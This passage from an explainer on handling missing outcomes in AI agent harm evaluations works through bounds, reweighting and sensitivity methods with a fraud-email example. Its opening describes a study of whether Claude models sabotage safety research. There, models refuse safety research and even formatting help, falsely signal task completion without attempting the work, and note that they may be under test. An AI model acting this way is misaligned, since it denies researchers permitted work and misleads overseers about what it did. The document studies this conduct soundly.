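The last branch tends to show few refusals because the auditor keeps going back until it finds a branch without one, so its score partly reflects the auditor's skill. The any-branch measure rises with the number of branches, because each one is another chance for the behaviour to appear. If a model sabotages 2% of branches independently, it will do so at least once in 2% of scenarios with one branch but in about 10% of scenarios with five. A model that refuses more often gets more rollbacks, and so more chances to show the behaviour.

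Some tests ran without a user, in the automatic loop that led some models to comply after refusing. In these tests, the auditor had to send at least five reminders before it could roll back. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often called the tool that signals completion without attempting the task. Software that checked only for that signal would record the episode as completed.

The researchers confirmed no sabotage by any of the four models. A grader model flagged possible sabotage on at least one branch of a few runs, but people read some of these and judged all of those they read to be false alarms. In most, the model had done less than its best work and stated a reasonable reason for doing so.

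The study shows its refusal rates in charts and gives no percentages in the text. The Opus 4.5 preview and Sonnet 4.5 refused often, and far more often on safety research than on general research such as improving a model's mathematics. Opus 4.1 refused much less, and the researchers did not see similar refusals from GPT-5. Telling a model that the research would change the model itself made no overall difference. Reasoning before answering slightly reduced refusals by the Opus 4.5 preview but had little effect on Sonnet 4.5. Stated reasons for refusing included disagreement with the research goal, discomfort about helping to train themselves, and the lack of human approval for changes with wide effects.

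The test may not be the only cause of these refusals. Sonnet 4.5 also refused to help the researchers format text for the study, because that would assist research on deception or harmful capabilities.

The null result is most informative about the scenarios in which a model took on the work, since a model that refuses a task can't secretly do it badly. Suppose a model faced 100 independent scenarios and sabotaged none. The 95% upper limit on its sabotage rate per attempt would be about 3%. If it had refused 60 of them, the limit for the 40 it accepted would be about 7%.

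The missing scenarios are also the most informative ones. The two Claude models refused most often when the research would make models less independent or less inclined to preserve themselves, which is where a model that disagreed would have the strongest motive to sabotage. The evidence for these two models is therefore weakest on the tasks that matter most. (The institute's later continuation tests, which start a model partway through a task, try to get more episodes to the choice.)

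Even among accepted tasks, the result depends on the grader model. The researchers found the grader hard to tune because they had no confirmed case of sabotage to learn from, so nobody knows how much sabotage it would miss. They add that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that it won't be caught. The Opus 4.5 preview mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5%.

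### What reporting standards require

The US standards agency NIST released a draft guide to benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists sections on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results, but gives no rule for disclosing refusals or errors.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the draft and goes into more detail. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators record whether safeguards were on, document any change they made to prompts to reduce refusals, and read logs for subtle refusals. But it doesn't specify whether a refusal should count as zero or be left out of the average. It also excludes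 tests of refusals, agents and a model's tendency to behave in certain ways, which together cover most harmful-compliance tests of agents.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, has the most specific rule on refusals. It requires developers to state which safeguards were active and whether the testers tried to get around them. For full credit, developers should also disclose how much refusals affected the test, where applicable, for example by giving the number of items the model refused. Other criteria cover the number of items and runs and the limits on time or tokens, but no criterion in the checklist requires a count of runs that ended in errors or halts.

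In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which predate it. The developers did not fully meet its related requirements. None of the reports gave full details of how the testers had prompted and equipped the model, which a reader would need to work out how many attempts each item got.

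A report could follow the standard's model wording and still leave the denominator unclear. In their sample text for the refusal criterion, McCaslin and colleagues mention "a high refusal rate" and the 12 hours staff spent getting around it, but they don't give the rate.

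## What can be concluded without knowing why episodes ended?

Evaluators usually can't tell what an agent would have done in the episodes that stopped early. They can still work out the lowest and highest harm rates that fit the results, because each missing outcome can only be yes or no.

### Filling in every missing outcome both ways

In the email test, the harm rate per attempt is at least 12%, which is the rate if none of the 10 errors would have ended in harm without the bug. If all 10 would have, the rate is 22%. The log is consistent with both figures and anything in between.

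The same reasoning works for any target quantity. As before, H is 1 if an episode ends in harm. Let M be 1 if the test doesn't show that outcome under the conditions that the target describes. Then

Pr(H = 1) = Pr(H = 1 and M = 0) + Pr(M = 1) × Pr(H = 1 | M = 1)

The log gives the first term, which is the observed harmful episodes as a share of all episodes, and it gives the missing share, Pr(M = 1). It says nothing about the last factor, the rate of harm among the missing outcomes, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Trying both extremes gives the worst-case bounds:

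Pr(H = 1 and M = 0) ≤ Pr(H = 1) ≤ Pr(H = 1 and M = 0) + Pr(M = 1)

The width of the range equals the share of episodes with missing outcomes, regardless of how the observed episodes turned out. Any narrower range requires an assumption, because the true value could be at either end.

Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, derived these bounds for any outcome with a known minimum and maximum, so they also cover scores that give partial credit. In his example, researchers interviewed 106 homeless men in Minneapolis in December 1985 and looked for them again six months later. They found 64, of whom 21 had a home. The share of all 106 with a home was therefore between 20%, if none of the 42 missing men had one, and 59%, if all of them did.

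In the email test, the target determines which stops are missing, and so how wide the range is:

| Question | Missing outcomes | Possible harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the deployed system do harm? | 10 errors | 12–22% |
| How often would it do harm with the filter off? | 10 errors, 10 blocks | 12–32% |
| How often would it do harm if no episode stopped early? | 10 errors, 10 blocks, 50 refusals | 12–82% |

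The first two rows require a log that distinguishes the kinds of stop. If the log recorded only that 70 episodes ended early, any of them might have been a bug, and the range for the deployed system would also be 12–82%. Labeling each stop correctly therefore narrows that range by 60 points, even though the label doesn't show what the agent would have done if the episode had continued.

Harm given a choice needs no bounds here, because the log shows the outcome of all 30 episodes that reached the choice. But using that 40% to answer the third question assumes that the other 70 episodes would have produced harm at the same rate. Manski (2026) argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that such an assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. It is especially doubtful for refusals, because they depend heavily on the task.

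### Large and small missing shares

The software error that removed about 16% of the *AgentHarm* tasks for Gemini models occurred when an agent called a tool that takes no inputs. Under the jailbreak, Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 56.1% on the remaining tasks. Those tasks contribute 0.84 × 56.1, or 47.1 points, to the full-set average, and the missing tasks could add 0 to 16 points, so that average lies between about 47% and 63%. Without the jailbreak, the reported average was 15.7%, and the full-set average lies between about 13% and 29%.

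The top of the first range is hard to believe. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 64.6% on harmless versions of the tasks, so it probably wouldn't have scored 100% on the missing harmful ones. Unlike the bounds, though, this argument depends on an assumption about how the missing tasks compare with the others.

When few outcomes are missing, the bounds can be narrow even if the losses are far from random. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash label videos that TikTok showed to test accounts in three countries. The model gave no usable verdict on 96 of 5,323 videos (1.8%), in most cases because Google's filter blocked the request. Where a search keyword revealed the topic, the filter blocked about 4.8% of videos from searches for nudity but few or none from searches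 for gambling. The missing videos are therefore probably more harmful than the rest. Saffari and Pierri counted them all as harmful, then all as harmless:

| Country | Reported share of harmful videos | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|
| France | 27.0% | 26.5–28.4% |
| Sweden | 28.0% | 27.5–29.5% |
| Italy | 35.5% | 35.0–36.5% |

None of these rates moves by more than 1.5 points. But the bounds allow only for missing verdicts, and wrong verdicts may matter much more in this audit. On a sample of 300 videos, the model agreed only modestly with native speakers (kappa 0.42). When Saffari and Pierri corrected for its mistakes, the rate for French accounts with a stated age of 40 rose to about 49%, above the 38% for Italian accounts of the same age. Before the correction, the Italian rate had been higher.

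When a large share of results is missing, the bounds can allow almost any result. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) gave 25 models 600 logic puzzles hidden in invented letters, receipts and logbooks, to test ability rather than harm. One of its scores, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of hidden facts a model recovers with the share of its stated facts that are right. Content filters blocked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of the 600 puzzles, and a connection failure removed one more. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 it answered, but its overall score is 0.023 because each missing answer counts as zero. If it had solved all the missing puzzles perfectly, its overall score would have been almost 1.

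Eisner therefore marks the scores of heavily filtered models as lower bounds. The 14 answers suggest that Fable 5.1 is good at these puzzles, but those answers may not be typical. The filter on a related model, Claude Opus 5, blocked all 120 puzzles written in formal notation and let most of the prose versions through, so the wording of a puzzle affects whether its score is missing. In a harm test, where zero is the best score, the same pattern of blocks would have put Fable 5.1 at or near the top.

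### When does a ranking survive?

Bounds on two rates also bound the difference between them. The smallest possible difference is the first system's lower bound minus the second's upper bound, and the largest is the first's upper bound minus the second's lower bound. This range is as wide as the two missing shares added together, so a comparison can be much less certain than either rate. In the Minneapolis survey, between 10% and 65% of the women had found a home, against 20–59% of the men. The difference could be anything from 45 points in the women's favour to 50 points in the men's.

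Suppose system A looks more harmful than system B. The order is certain, apart from sampling error, if A's lower bound is above B's upper bound. Since B's upper bound is its lower bound plus its missing share, the condition is

lower bound of A − lower bound of B > missing share of B

To apply this, an evaluator counts every missing outcome as harmless for both systems and checks whether the gap is larger than the missing share of the system that looks safer. A's missing share doesn't matter, because any harm among its missing outcomes would only widen the gap. The same test works for ability scores, with "higher-scoring" in place of "more harmful":

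| Comparison | Gap with missing outcomes at zero | Missing share of the lower one | Is the order certain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentHarm*, jailbreak: GPT-4o above Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25.6 points | 16% | Yes |
| *AgentHarm*, jailbreak: GPT-3.5 Turbo above Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9 points | 16% | No |
| *EnigmaForge*: GPT-6 Sol above Claude Opus 5 | 39.3 points | 29.3% | Yes |
| *EnigmaForge*: GPT-6 Sol above Claude Fable 5 | 34.1 points | 34.5% | No |
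| TikTok audit: Italy above Sweden | 7.5 points | 2.0% | Yes |
| TikTok audit: Sweden above France | 1.0 point | 1.9% | No |

Saffari and Pierri say that their worst-case calculation preserves the order of the three countries, with Sweden level with or above France. That is true if the missing videos are all harmful in both France and Sweden, or all harmless in both. But if the missing French videos are all harmful and the missing Swedish ones are all harmless, France moves ahead of Sweden, 28.4% to 27.5%. Italy stays first in every case.

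GPT-6 Sol had the highest F1 in *EnigmaForge*, 0.966, and answered every puzzle. Of the other 24 models, only Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra could have overtaken it if all their missing answers had been perfect. GPT-6 Astra lost 50 answers to connection failures. The filters therefore make it uncertain which model would have won, but they aren't the reason Claude Opus 5 finished behind GPT-6 Sol.

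If a comparison fails the test, the two systems may still differ a great deal, but the results can't show which ranks higher over the full set of tasks. One option, as with agents that reach different attacks, is to compare the two only on shared tasks, which here are the 84% of *AgentHarm* tasks that Gemini attempted.

The same arithmetic also works for comparing one agent with and without an attack. The jailbreak raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's reported harm score by 40.4 points. If the missing tasks had the scores that make this increase smallest, it would still be about 18 points (from 29.2% to 47.1%), and at most it would be about 50. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but the jailbreak raised the harm score whatever the missing tasks would have scored.

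### What can zero harmful episodes show?

A developer might report that an agent did nothing harmful in any episode that reached the choice. Suppose the 30 reached episodes in the email test had all been harmless, with the same early stops as before. The lower bound is now zero for every question, and the upper bound is the missing share:

| Question | Highest harm rate that fits zero observed harm |
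|---|---|
| Deployed system | 10% |
| Filter off | 20% |
| No early stops | 70% |

These figures leave out sampling error. Even among the reached episodes, 30 harmless results don't prove that the rate of harm is zero. If the true rate were 9.5%, an evaluator would still see no harm in 30 independent episodes about 5% of the time, so 9.5% is the 95% upper limit. For the deployed system, the least favourable case is that all 10 episodes that ended in errors would otherwise have been harmful. Ten harmful episodes out of 100 give a 95% upper limit of about 16%.

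With ten times as many episodes and the same pattern, the developer could report no harm in 300 episodes that reached the choice. The upper limit on harm given a choice would fall from 9.5% to about 1%. But 700 episodes would have stopped early, so the 70% in the last row would not change. For the question in that row, 0 harmful in 300 is almost as weak a result as 0 harmful in 30.

If n of N episodes reach the choice and none of them ends in harm, the harm rate without early stops could be as high as (N − n)/N. To show that this rate is below 1% without assumptions about the missing outcomes, a developer needs more than 99% of episodes to reach the choice. The share of episodes that stop early and the margin for sampling error must together stay below 1%.

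### Why more episodes don't narrow the bounds

Sampling error arises because an evaluator runs only some of the episodes that could have been run, and it shrinks as the number of episodes grows. Missing outcomes create a second kind of uncertainty, which economists call an identification problem and which would remain even after infinitely many episodes. Manski explains that a larger sample adds missing outcomes as well as observed ones. If a bug crashes one episode in ten, it will crash about 1,000 in 10,000, so the missing share stays at about 10%.

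A complete interval has to allow for both. One simple method is to compute the ordinary 95% interval around each bound and report the lowest and highest values. For the deployed email agent, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points at the lower bound and 4.1 at the upper, so the interval runs from about 5.6% to 30.1%.

That is slightly wider than it needs to be. In 2004 the economists Guido Imbens and Charles Manski pointed out that there is only one true rate, and it can't be close to both ends of a wide range at once. If it sits at the lower bound, an interval will almost always miss it on the low side only. An interval that allows a 5% chance of error at each end therefore still covers the true rate at least 95% of the time. In practice, the evaluator extends each bound by 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96. (As the missing share approaches zero, the two ends come together and the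 multiplier has to rise back to 1.96.) With the same proportions and more episodes, the intervals are:

| Episodes started | Worst-case bounds | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12–22% | 6.7–28.8% |
| 1,000 | 12–22% | 10.3–24.2% |
| 10,000 | 12–22% | 11.5–22.7% |

The first 900 extra episodes narrow the interval by about eight points, and the next 9,000 narrow it by less than three. More episodes will never bring its width below ten points, so an evaluator with 1,000 episodes and a limited budget would do better to fix the bug than to run more.

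The formula assumes independent episodes, so an evaluator who runs the same few tasks many times has to account for variation between tasks as well. It also fails when no harm has been observed, because the estimated standard error at the lower bound is then zero. Exact limits, such as the 9.5% above, avoid that problem.

### Are the bounds too wide to use?

Statisticians have complained for decades that worst-case bounds are too wide. Manski recounts that William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey proposed a worst-case analysis of survey non-response in 1954, and that Cochran later played it down because the resulting values were too large to be useful. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) says that worst-case bounds on a treatment's effect are very conservative and often include zero.

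That criticism is strongest for studies that compare two treatments without random assignment. Researchers see each person's outcome under only one treatment, so the missing shares for the two treatments add up to 100%. For a yes-or-no outcome, the range for the effect is then always 100 percentage points wide and always includes zero. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) therefore says that the data alone cannot establish the direction of the effect. An agent evaluator can run the same task with and without the attack, so only the outcomes of runs that stopped early are missing. This is why the bounds could establish the direction of the jailbreak's effect on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

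The complaint is largely fair, though, for a test in which most episodes end in refusals. A security team can learn very little from a range of 12–82% about what the agent would do once somebody gets past its refusals. But a single figure such as 40% isn't better evidence about those episodes, because it depends on an assumption that the reader can't see. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

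A wide range can also be enough for a decision. If a company won't release an email agent that commits fraud in more than 5% of attempts, it can reject this one because the lower bound is 12% (ignoring sampling error).

When the range of possible harm rates includes the company's limit, the company needs a rule for deciding whether to release the agent. One option that Manski recommends is minimax regret, which means choosing the action whose worst possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. The company can apply this rule without knowing what the missing episodes would have shown. Suppose, unrealistically, that releasing the agent does good below a harm rate of 20% and damage above it, in proportion to the distance from 20%. With the filter on, the rate is 12–22%. Releasing the agent could fall short of the best choice by at most 2 points, if the rate is 22%, and holding it back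 could fall short by 8, if the rate is 12%, so the company would release it. With the filter off, the rate is 12–32%. Releasing the agent could now fall short by 12 points, while holding it back could still fall short by only 8, so the company would hold it back.

Evaluators who need a narrower range can add assumptions, and *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* recommends reporting how much each one shrinks the bounds. Some assumptions are modest. For example, *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) tightens the bounds on HIV prevalence in Malawi by assuming that the loss of test results through careless record-keeping or a house move was unrelated to infection, while assuming nothing about the other missing results. An agent evaluator could similarly assume that power cuts are unrelated to whether the agent would have complied, and still assume nothing about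 refusals.

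## Which assumptions narrow the range, and can they be checked?

If no episode in the email test had stopped early, the agent could have done harm in anywhere from 12% to 82% of them. To narrow that range, an evaluator has to assume something about how the 70 stopped episodes would have compared with the 30 that reached the choice.

### Reweighting the reached episodes

Under the missing-at-random assumption, stopped and reached episodes with the same recorded features would have ended in harm equally often. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2024) describes this as a common assumption, and one that gives a single value instead of a range. Suppose half of the 100 email tasks disguise the fraud as marketing and half ask for it openly:

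| | Disguised fraud | Open fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes started | 50 | 50 |
| Reached the choice | 25 | 5 |
| Fraudulent email sent | 8 | 4 |
| Harm given a choice | 32% | 80% |
| Weight of each reached episode | 2 | 10 |

Half the disguised tasks reached the choice, so each episode that reached it gets a weight of 2. Only one in ten open-fraud tasks did, so those episodes get a weight of 10. The weighted count of harmful episodes is 8 × 2 + 4 × 10 = 56 out of 100 started tasks, a rate of 56%. The unweighted rate is lower, at 40%, because open fraud makes up half the tasks but only 5 of the 30 episodes that reached the choice.

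Let X stand for the recorded features and π(X) for the chance that an episode with those features reaches the choice. Over N episodes, the calculation is

harm rate = (1/N) × Σ R × H / π(X)

Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting. It becomes unstable when some chances are close to zero, because a few episodes then carry very large weights. If the agent had held back in one more of the open-fraud episodes, the rate would have been 46% instead of 56%.

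A doubly robust estimator adds a prediction, μ(X), of how often episodes with features X end in harm. Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*, give a formula that in the notation used here is

harm rate = (1/N) × Σ [μ(X) + R × (H − μ(X)) / π(X)]

The first term is the predicted harm for every episode, including the stopped ones. The second corrects it by adding the weighted prediction errors from the episodes that reached the choice. In large samples the estimate is right if either the predictions or the weights are right. Suppose the weights are right but the evaluator wrongly predicts 40% harm for both kinds of fraud. The predictions add up to 40 harmful episodes, and the corrections are −4 for disguised fraud and +20 for open fraud, which gives 56 again. If the predictions are right but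 the evaluator wrongly uses a 30% chance of reaching the choice for both kinds, the errors within each kind cancel and the estimate is still 56. If the evaluator makes both mistakes, the estimate is 40.

Zeng and colleagues tried the method on 81,937 messages from 9,808 conversations that people had rated for qualities such as humor and toxicity. They hid some of the ratings and tried to recover the true averages. Dropping the unrated messages gave intervals that missed the truth, while the doubly robust estimates came closer. But the researchers had hidden the ratings according to recorded features, so the missing-at-random assumption was true by design. The test therefore supports the formula but can't show that real gaps follow the assumption. (It also has a warning for evaluators who run the same task many times. Messages in one conversation resemble each other, and when the researchers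 treated them as independent, the interval for humor was too narrow to include the true average.)

The assumption is doubtful for refusals, even within one kind of task. An agent may refuse the most alarming open-fraud requests, and it might have declined those at the send tool too. In that case, 56% is too high. It would be too low if a filter stopped the most convincing drafts.

### Tasks that the model always refuses

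Zeng and colleagues' version of the assumption also requires every kind of case to have some chance of being observed. This requirement isn't met when a model refuses every task of one kind, as three models did in *ABC-Bench* on the task of disguising DNA sequences.

Suppose all 50 open-fraud episodes stop early, so the 30 reached episodes all involve disguised fraud, and 12 of those are harmful. The formulas still return a number, even though there is no reached open-fraud episode to reweight. Inverse probability weighting gives 20%, because it estimates 20 harmful episodes for disguised fraud and adds none for open fraud. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N and gives 40%, which amounts to assuming that open fraud leads to harm as often as disguised fraud. A doubly robust estimator can extend its predictions from disguised fraud to open fraud, but the log contains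 no evidence to support this.

A range is more defensible. If we assume that outcomes in the disguised half are missing at random, that half contributes 20 points to the harm rate. The open half could add 0 to 50 points, so the harm rate is between 20% and 70%, which is narrower than 12–82% but still wide.

### Why reweighting changed nothing in MIRROR

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) compares several treatments of missing results in one experiment. The benchmark tests whether language models can identify the subjects they are weak in and act accordingly. In its agent experiment, each task has two parts from different subjects, and the model can answer a part itself, use a tool or pass it on. The confident failure rate is the share of parts in a model's weak subjects that it answered itself and got wrong. Wang measured this rate when the models chose among these options and again when an outside program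 took parts in weak subjects away from them.

About 28% of the results for these parts were missing because calls to the models' providers had failed. The outcome is a wrong answer instead of a harmful act, and the gaps are errors instead of refusals, but the statistical problem is the same:

| Treatment of missing results | Failure rate, model decides | Failure rate, program decides | Average reduction |
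|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 64.5% | 18.9% | 72.9% |
| Left out, with the rest reweighted | 64.6% | 18.9% | 72.9% |
| Counted as wrong | 70.6% | 34.9% | 55.5% |
| "Moderate" bound, missing not at random | not given | not given | 12.3–77.8% |

(The last column doesn't follow exactly from the other two, probably because Wang averaged each model's own reduction. The main text gives slightly different figures, 73.5% instead of 72.9% and 55.9% instead of 55.5%.)

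Wang doesn't explain why reweighting made no difference, but the arithmetic suggests some reasons. When an evaluator divides by the sum of the weights, reweighting changes a rate by

Cov(weight, outcome) / average weight

where both parts cover only the observed results. The weights can vary a lot without moving the rate, as long as they are unrelated to the outcome. Wang's tests indicate that the gaps were not completely random, so the features behind the weights may simply have had little to do with confident failure. The averaging could also be responsible. If Wang calculated a rate for each model and then averaged the rates, any weights that differ only between models cancel out.

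A third possibility is that much of the missing data came from models that had no results to reweight. Wang excluded two models, one because every call to it had failed, and puts failed calls at only 3–4% of records for the remaining models. The 28% loss may therefore include records from the excluded models. None of these explanations implies that the missing results resembled the observed ones, so the matching 72.9% figures are weak evidence that the missing data did not bias the result.

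Counting missing results as wrong raises both failure rates, so it isn't the worst case for the outside program. In the worst case, the missing answers were right when the model decided and wrong when the program decided. The bound in the last row reaches down to 12.3% because it allows the missing answers to differ between the two.

The appendix doesn't define that bound's setting, α = 0.5. Bounds of this kind limit how far missing results may differ from observed ones, so readers need to know what α measures to judge whether "moderate" is the right word. The low end is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. The rise in the failure rates when missing results count as wrong implies that about 17% of results were missing on one side and 20% on the other. With those shares, even worst-case bounds on the average rates would put the reduction between about 35% and 78%. Averaging model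 by model might explain the difference. The whole published range is above zero, however, so under this bound the program reduces confident failures.

### How different would the stopped episodes have to be?

Instead of assuming that stopped and reached episodes are alike, an evaluator can say how much they might differ and see what happens to the rate. The odds of harm are the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm. In the 30 reached episodes they are 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67. Let the odds in the stopped episodes be λ times that. If p is the harm rate in reached episodes and q the rate in stopped ones, then

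q = λp / (1 − p + λp)

harm rate with no early stops = Pr(R = 1) × p + Pr(R = 0) × q

| λ | Harm in stopped episodes | Harm with no early stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 29.5% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 57.1% | 52% |
| 5 | 76.9% | 65.8% |
| No limit | 100% | 82% |

Assuming that λ lies between 0.5 and 2 narrows the range from 12–82% to 29.5–52%. λ = 2 also means that the odds of an early stop are twice as high for an episode that would have ended in harm as for one that wouldn't. This may be easier to judge when a filter causes the stops, because its makers often know how well it separates harmful from harmless text.

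The evaluator can use a different multiple for each kind of stop. With 1 for errors, 4 for provider blocks and 0.25 for refusals, the rate is about 30%.

The breakdown point is the value of λ at which a conclusion reverses. For a conclusion that the harm rate is above or below some level c, the evaluator first finds the harm rate in stopped episodes that would bring the total to exactly c:

q* = (c − Pr(R = 1) × p) / Pr(R = 0)

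The breakdown point is the odds of q* divided by the odds of p. It is about 0.19 for the claim that the email agent would do harm in more than 20% of episodes, so that claim holds unless the odds of harm in stopped episodes are less than about a fifth of the odds in reached ones. For the claim that the agent would do harm in less than half of episodes, the breakdown point is about 1.8, so that claim fails only if the odds of harm in stopped episodes are at least about 1.8 times the odds in reached ones.

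Recorded features suggest which multiples are realistic. In the example with disguised and open fraud, reweighting by kind of task raised the rate to 56%, which corresponds to a λ of about 2.5. This adjustment is enough to overturn the "less than half" claim, even before the evaluator allows for unrecorded features.

*Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) credits Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski with the first formal definition of this kind of breakdown point, in 1995. Ober-Reynolds (2026), in *Robustness to missing data*, uses a different scale, from 0 to 1, for how well the outcome and the recorded features together predict whether a result is missing. He applied it to a trial of school scholarships for girls in Niger, in which about 10% of results were missing. The scholarships reduced the share who married by 7 percentage points, and the breakdown point for that finding was 0.17. Recorded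 features alone accounted for 0.05, which seems to leave some margin, but the lower confidence limit for the breakdown point was 0.06, so sampling error could remove nearly all of that margin. The scholarships also reduced the dropout rate by 21 percentage points, and no pattern in the missing results could overturn that finding.

### Switching a filter at random

Some outside information can replace a guess about λ with a measurement. An instrument, in this setting, is something that changes whether an outcome is observed but has no other effect on it. If an evaluator turns the provider's filter on or off at random for each episode, the two sets of episodes are alike on average except for the blocks. Any extra harm with the filter off must then come from episodes that the filter would have stopped:

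harm among blocked episodes = [Pr(H = 1 with filter off) − Pr(H = 1 with filter on)] / Pr(block with filter on)

Suppose 12% of episodes end in harm with the filter on and 18% with it off, and the filter blocks 10% of episodes. Then 6/10, or 60%, of the blocked episodes would have ended in harm without the filter, and λ for provider blocks is 2.25. If the evaluator had recorded no other features, the estimate assuming missing at random would have been 40%.

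The method needs many episodes because it divides a small difference by a small share. With 100 episodes in each setting, the 95% interval for the six-point difference runs from about −4 to 16 points, which is too wide to be useful. With 10,000 in each, the interval runs from about 5 to 7 points, which implies that the harm rate among blocked episodes is between roughly 50% and 70%.

The filter must also leave all other episodes unchanged. This assumption would fail if the provider served a different version of the model to customers without the filter, or if the agent saw a notice that nobody was checking its messages. A randomly chosen time limit could serve the same purpose for halts, provided the agent doesn't adjust its work because it knows the limit.

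Refusals are much harder to switch off this way, because the same model produces both the refusal and the later choice. New wording or further training that gets the model past its refusal will probably also affect what it does when it reaches the send tool. In the email test, the filter experiment raises the lower bound on the harm rate if no runs stopped early from 12% to 18%, but it lowers the upper bound by at most four percentage points because the refusals remain.

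### Predicting the missing choices

An evaluator could also ask another model to read each stopped episode and predict what the agent would have done. *Partial Identification under Missing Data Using Weak Shadow Variables from Pretrained Models* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) uses predictions to rule out some possible values for the missing outcomes. Filling in the outcomes with the predictions directly would carry over every mistake the predictor makes.

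Suppose the predictor reads the task in all 100 email episodes and answers "would send" or "wouldn't send". In the reached episodes, the evaluator can compare its answers with what happened. It said "would send" for 9 of the 12 harmful episodes (75%) and for 6 of the 18 harmless ones (33%). In the 70 stopped episodes, it said "would send" 40 times. If its answers follow the same pattern there, and x of the stopped episodes would have ended in harm, then

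0.75x + (70 − x)/3 = 40

Solving gives x = 40, so the harm rate with no early stops is (12 + 40)/100, or 52%. The predictor is wrong fairly often, but its mistakes don't bias this estimate as long as they are equally common in both sets of episodes. If its answers were unrelated to the outcome, the equation would not constrain x, and the range would stay at 12–82%.

The method requires that, among episodes with the same true outcome and recorded features, the prediction is unrelated to whether the outcome is missing. If the outcome is yes-or-no and the predictor is informative, this condition determines a single value. With more possible outcomes, such as ratings from 1 to 5, it may give only a range. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong report that the predictions shortened the intervals by 75–83% in experiments on customer-service dialogues, and a later version of the paper gives about 89%. The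 dialogues were real, but the researchers simulated which ratings were missing.

Refusals can easily break the condition. A predictor that reads only the task may respond to the same signs of fraud that make the agent refuse. It would then predict harm more often for stopped tasks than for reached tasks with the same true outcome. If it predicts "would send" for half of the harmless stopped episodes instead of a third, the same 40 "would send" predictions imply that only 20 of the stopped episodes would have ended in harm, and the estimated rate drops from 52% to 32%. Recording how blatant each request is would help, but only if some blatant requests reach the choice.

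Customer-service ratings are also an easier case, because the whole conversation exists whether or not the customer leaves a rating. The method suits a run that crashes just before calling the send tool much better than a refusal at the first prompt, which leaves the predictor no draft or earlier steps to use.

Asking more models doesn't remove the need for an assumption about error rates. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen and Tamer, 2026) studies cases where the truth is never observed and the models' mistakes may be related in any way. Without further restrictions, the true rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, however many models answer. Agent evaluators are better off because they observe the truth in the reached episodes, but they still have to assume that the error rates there also apply to the stopped ones.

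### Which assumptions can the data contradict?

The log can contradict some of these assumptions, but passing a check doesn't establish that an assumption is true. These are the results that would count against each one in the email test, allowing for sampling error:

| Assumption | Result that would contradict it |
|---|---|
| Stops are completely random | Some kinds of task stop more often than others |
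| Every kind of task can reach the choice | One kind never does, over many attempts |
| Missing at random, given the recorded features | None |
| A chosen value or range for λ | None |
| The filter affects harm only by blocking episodes | Harm among blocked episodes comes out below 0% or above 100% |
| The predictor's error rates carry over to stopped episodes | It says "would send" for less than 33% or more than 75% of them |

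For example, if 25% of episodes ended in harm with the filter off, the harm rate among blocked episodes would be 13/10, or 130%. That is impossible, so turning off the filter must have changed something else. But if turning it off added only a little harm to other episodes, the estimate might be 70% instead of 60%, and we couldn't detect the error from the data.

Testing the missing-at-random assumption requires finding some of the missing outcomes. Molina-Millán and Macours (2025), in *Attrition in Randomized Controlled Trials*, did this with four randomised experiments whose staff had tracked down hard-to-find participants. Leaving these participants out could make the estimated effects substantially too large or too small, even when equal shares were missing from the groups being compared. According to Ober-Reynolds, reweighting the easy-to-find participants made little difference to the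 estimates, as in *MIRROR*, but adding the tracked participants often changed them.

To check whether crashed episodes are missing at random, an evaluator can fix the bug and rerun a random sample of them. If 8 in 10 end in harm, against 4 in 10 of comparable reached episodes, they weren't missing at random. Rerunning a refused episode unchanged may only produce another refusal, and changing the prompt or the model to avoid one also changes what the evaluator is measuring.

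## How can an attack's effect be measured when it also changes refusals?

In the email test, an attack removed all 50 refusals, but harm given a choice fell from 40% to 35% because tasks the agent had previously refused now reached the choice. To measure how the attack changes the agent's decision, an evaluator has to compare the same tasks with and without the attack.

### Two results for every task

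Each task has two potential outcomes, its result with the attack and its result without it. R(attack) and R(no attack) indicate whether the task would reach the choice in each condition, and H(attack) and H(no attack) indicate whether it would end in harm. If an episode stops early, H is 0.

Doctors face the same gap when patients die before a measurement. One radiotherapy trial, SCORAD, compared a single dose with several and measured patients' general health after eight weeks. *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death* sorts its patients into four groups by whether they would have survived those weeks under each treatment. Email tasks divide in the same way:

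| Group | Reaches the choice without the attack | Reaches the choice with the attack | Matching patients |
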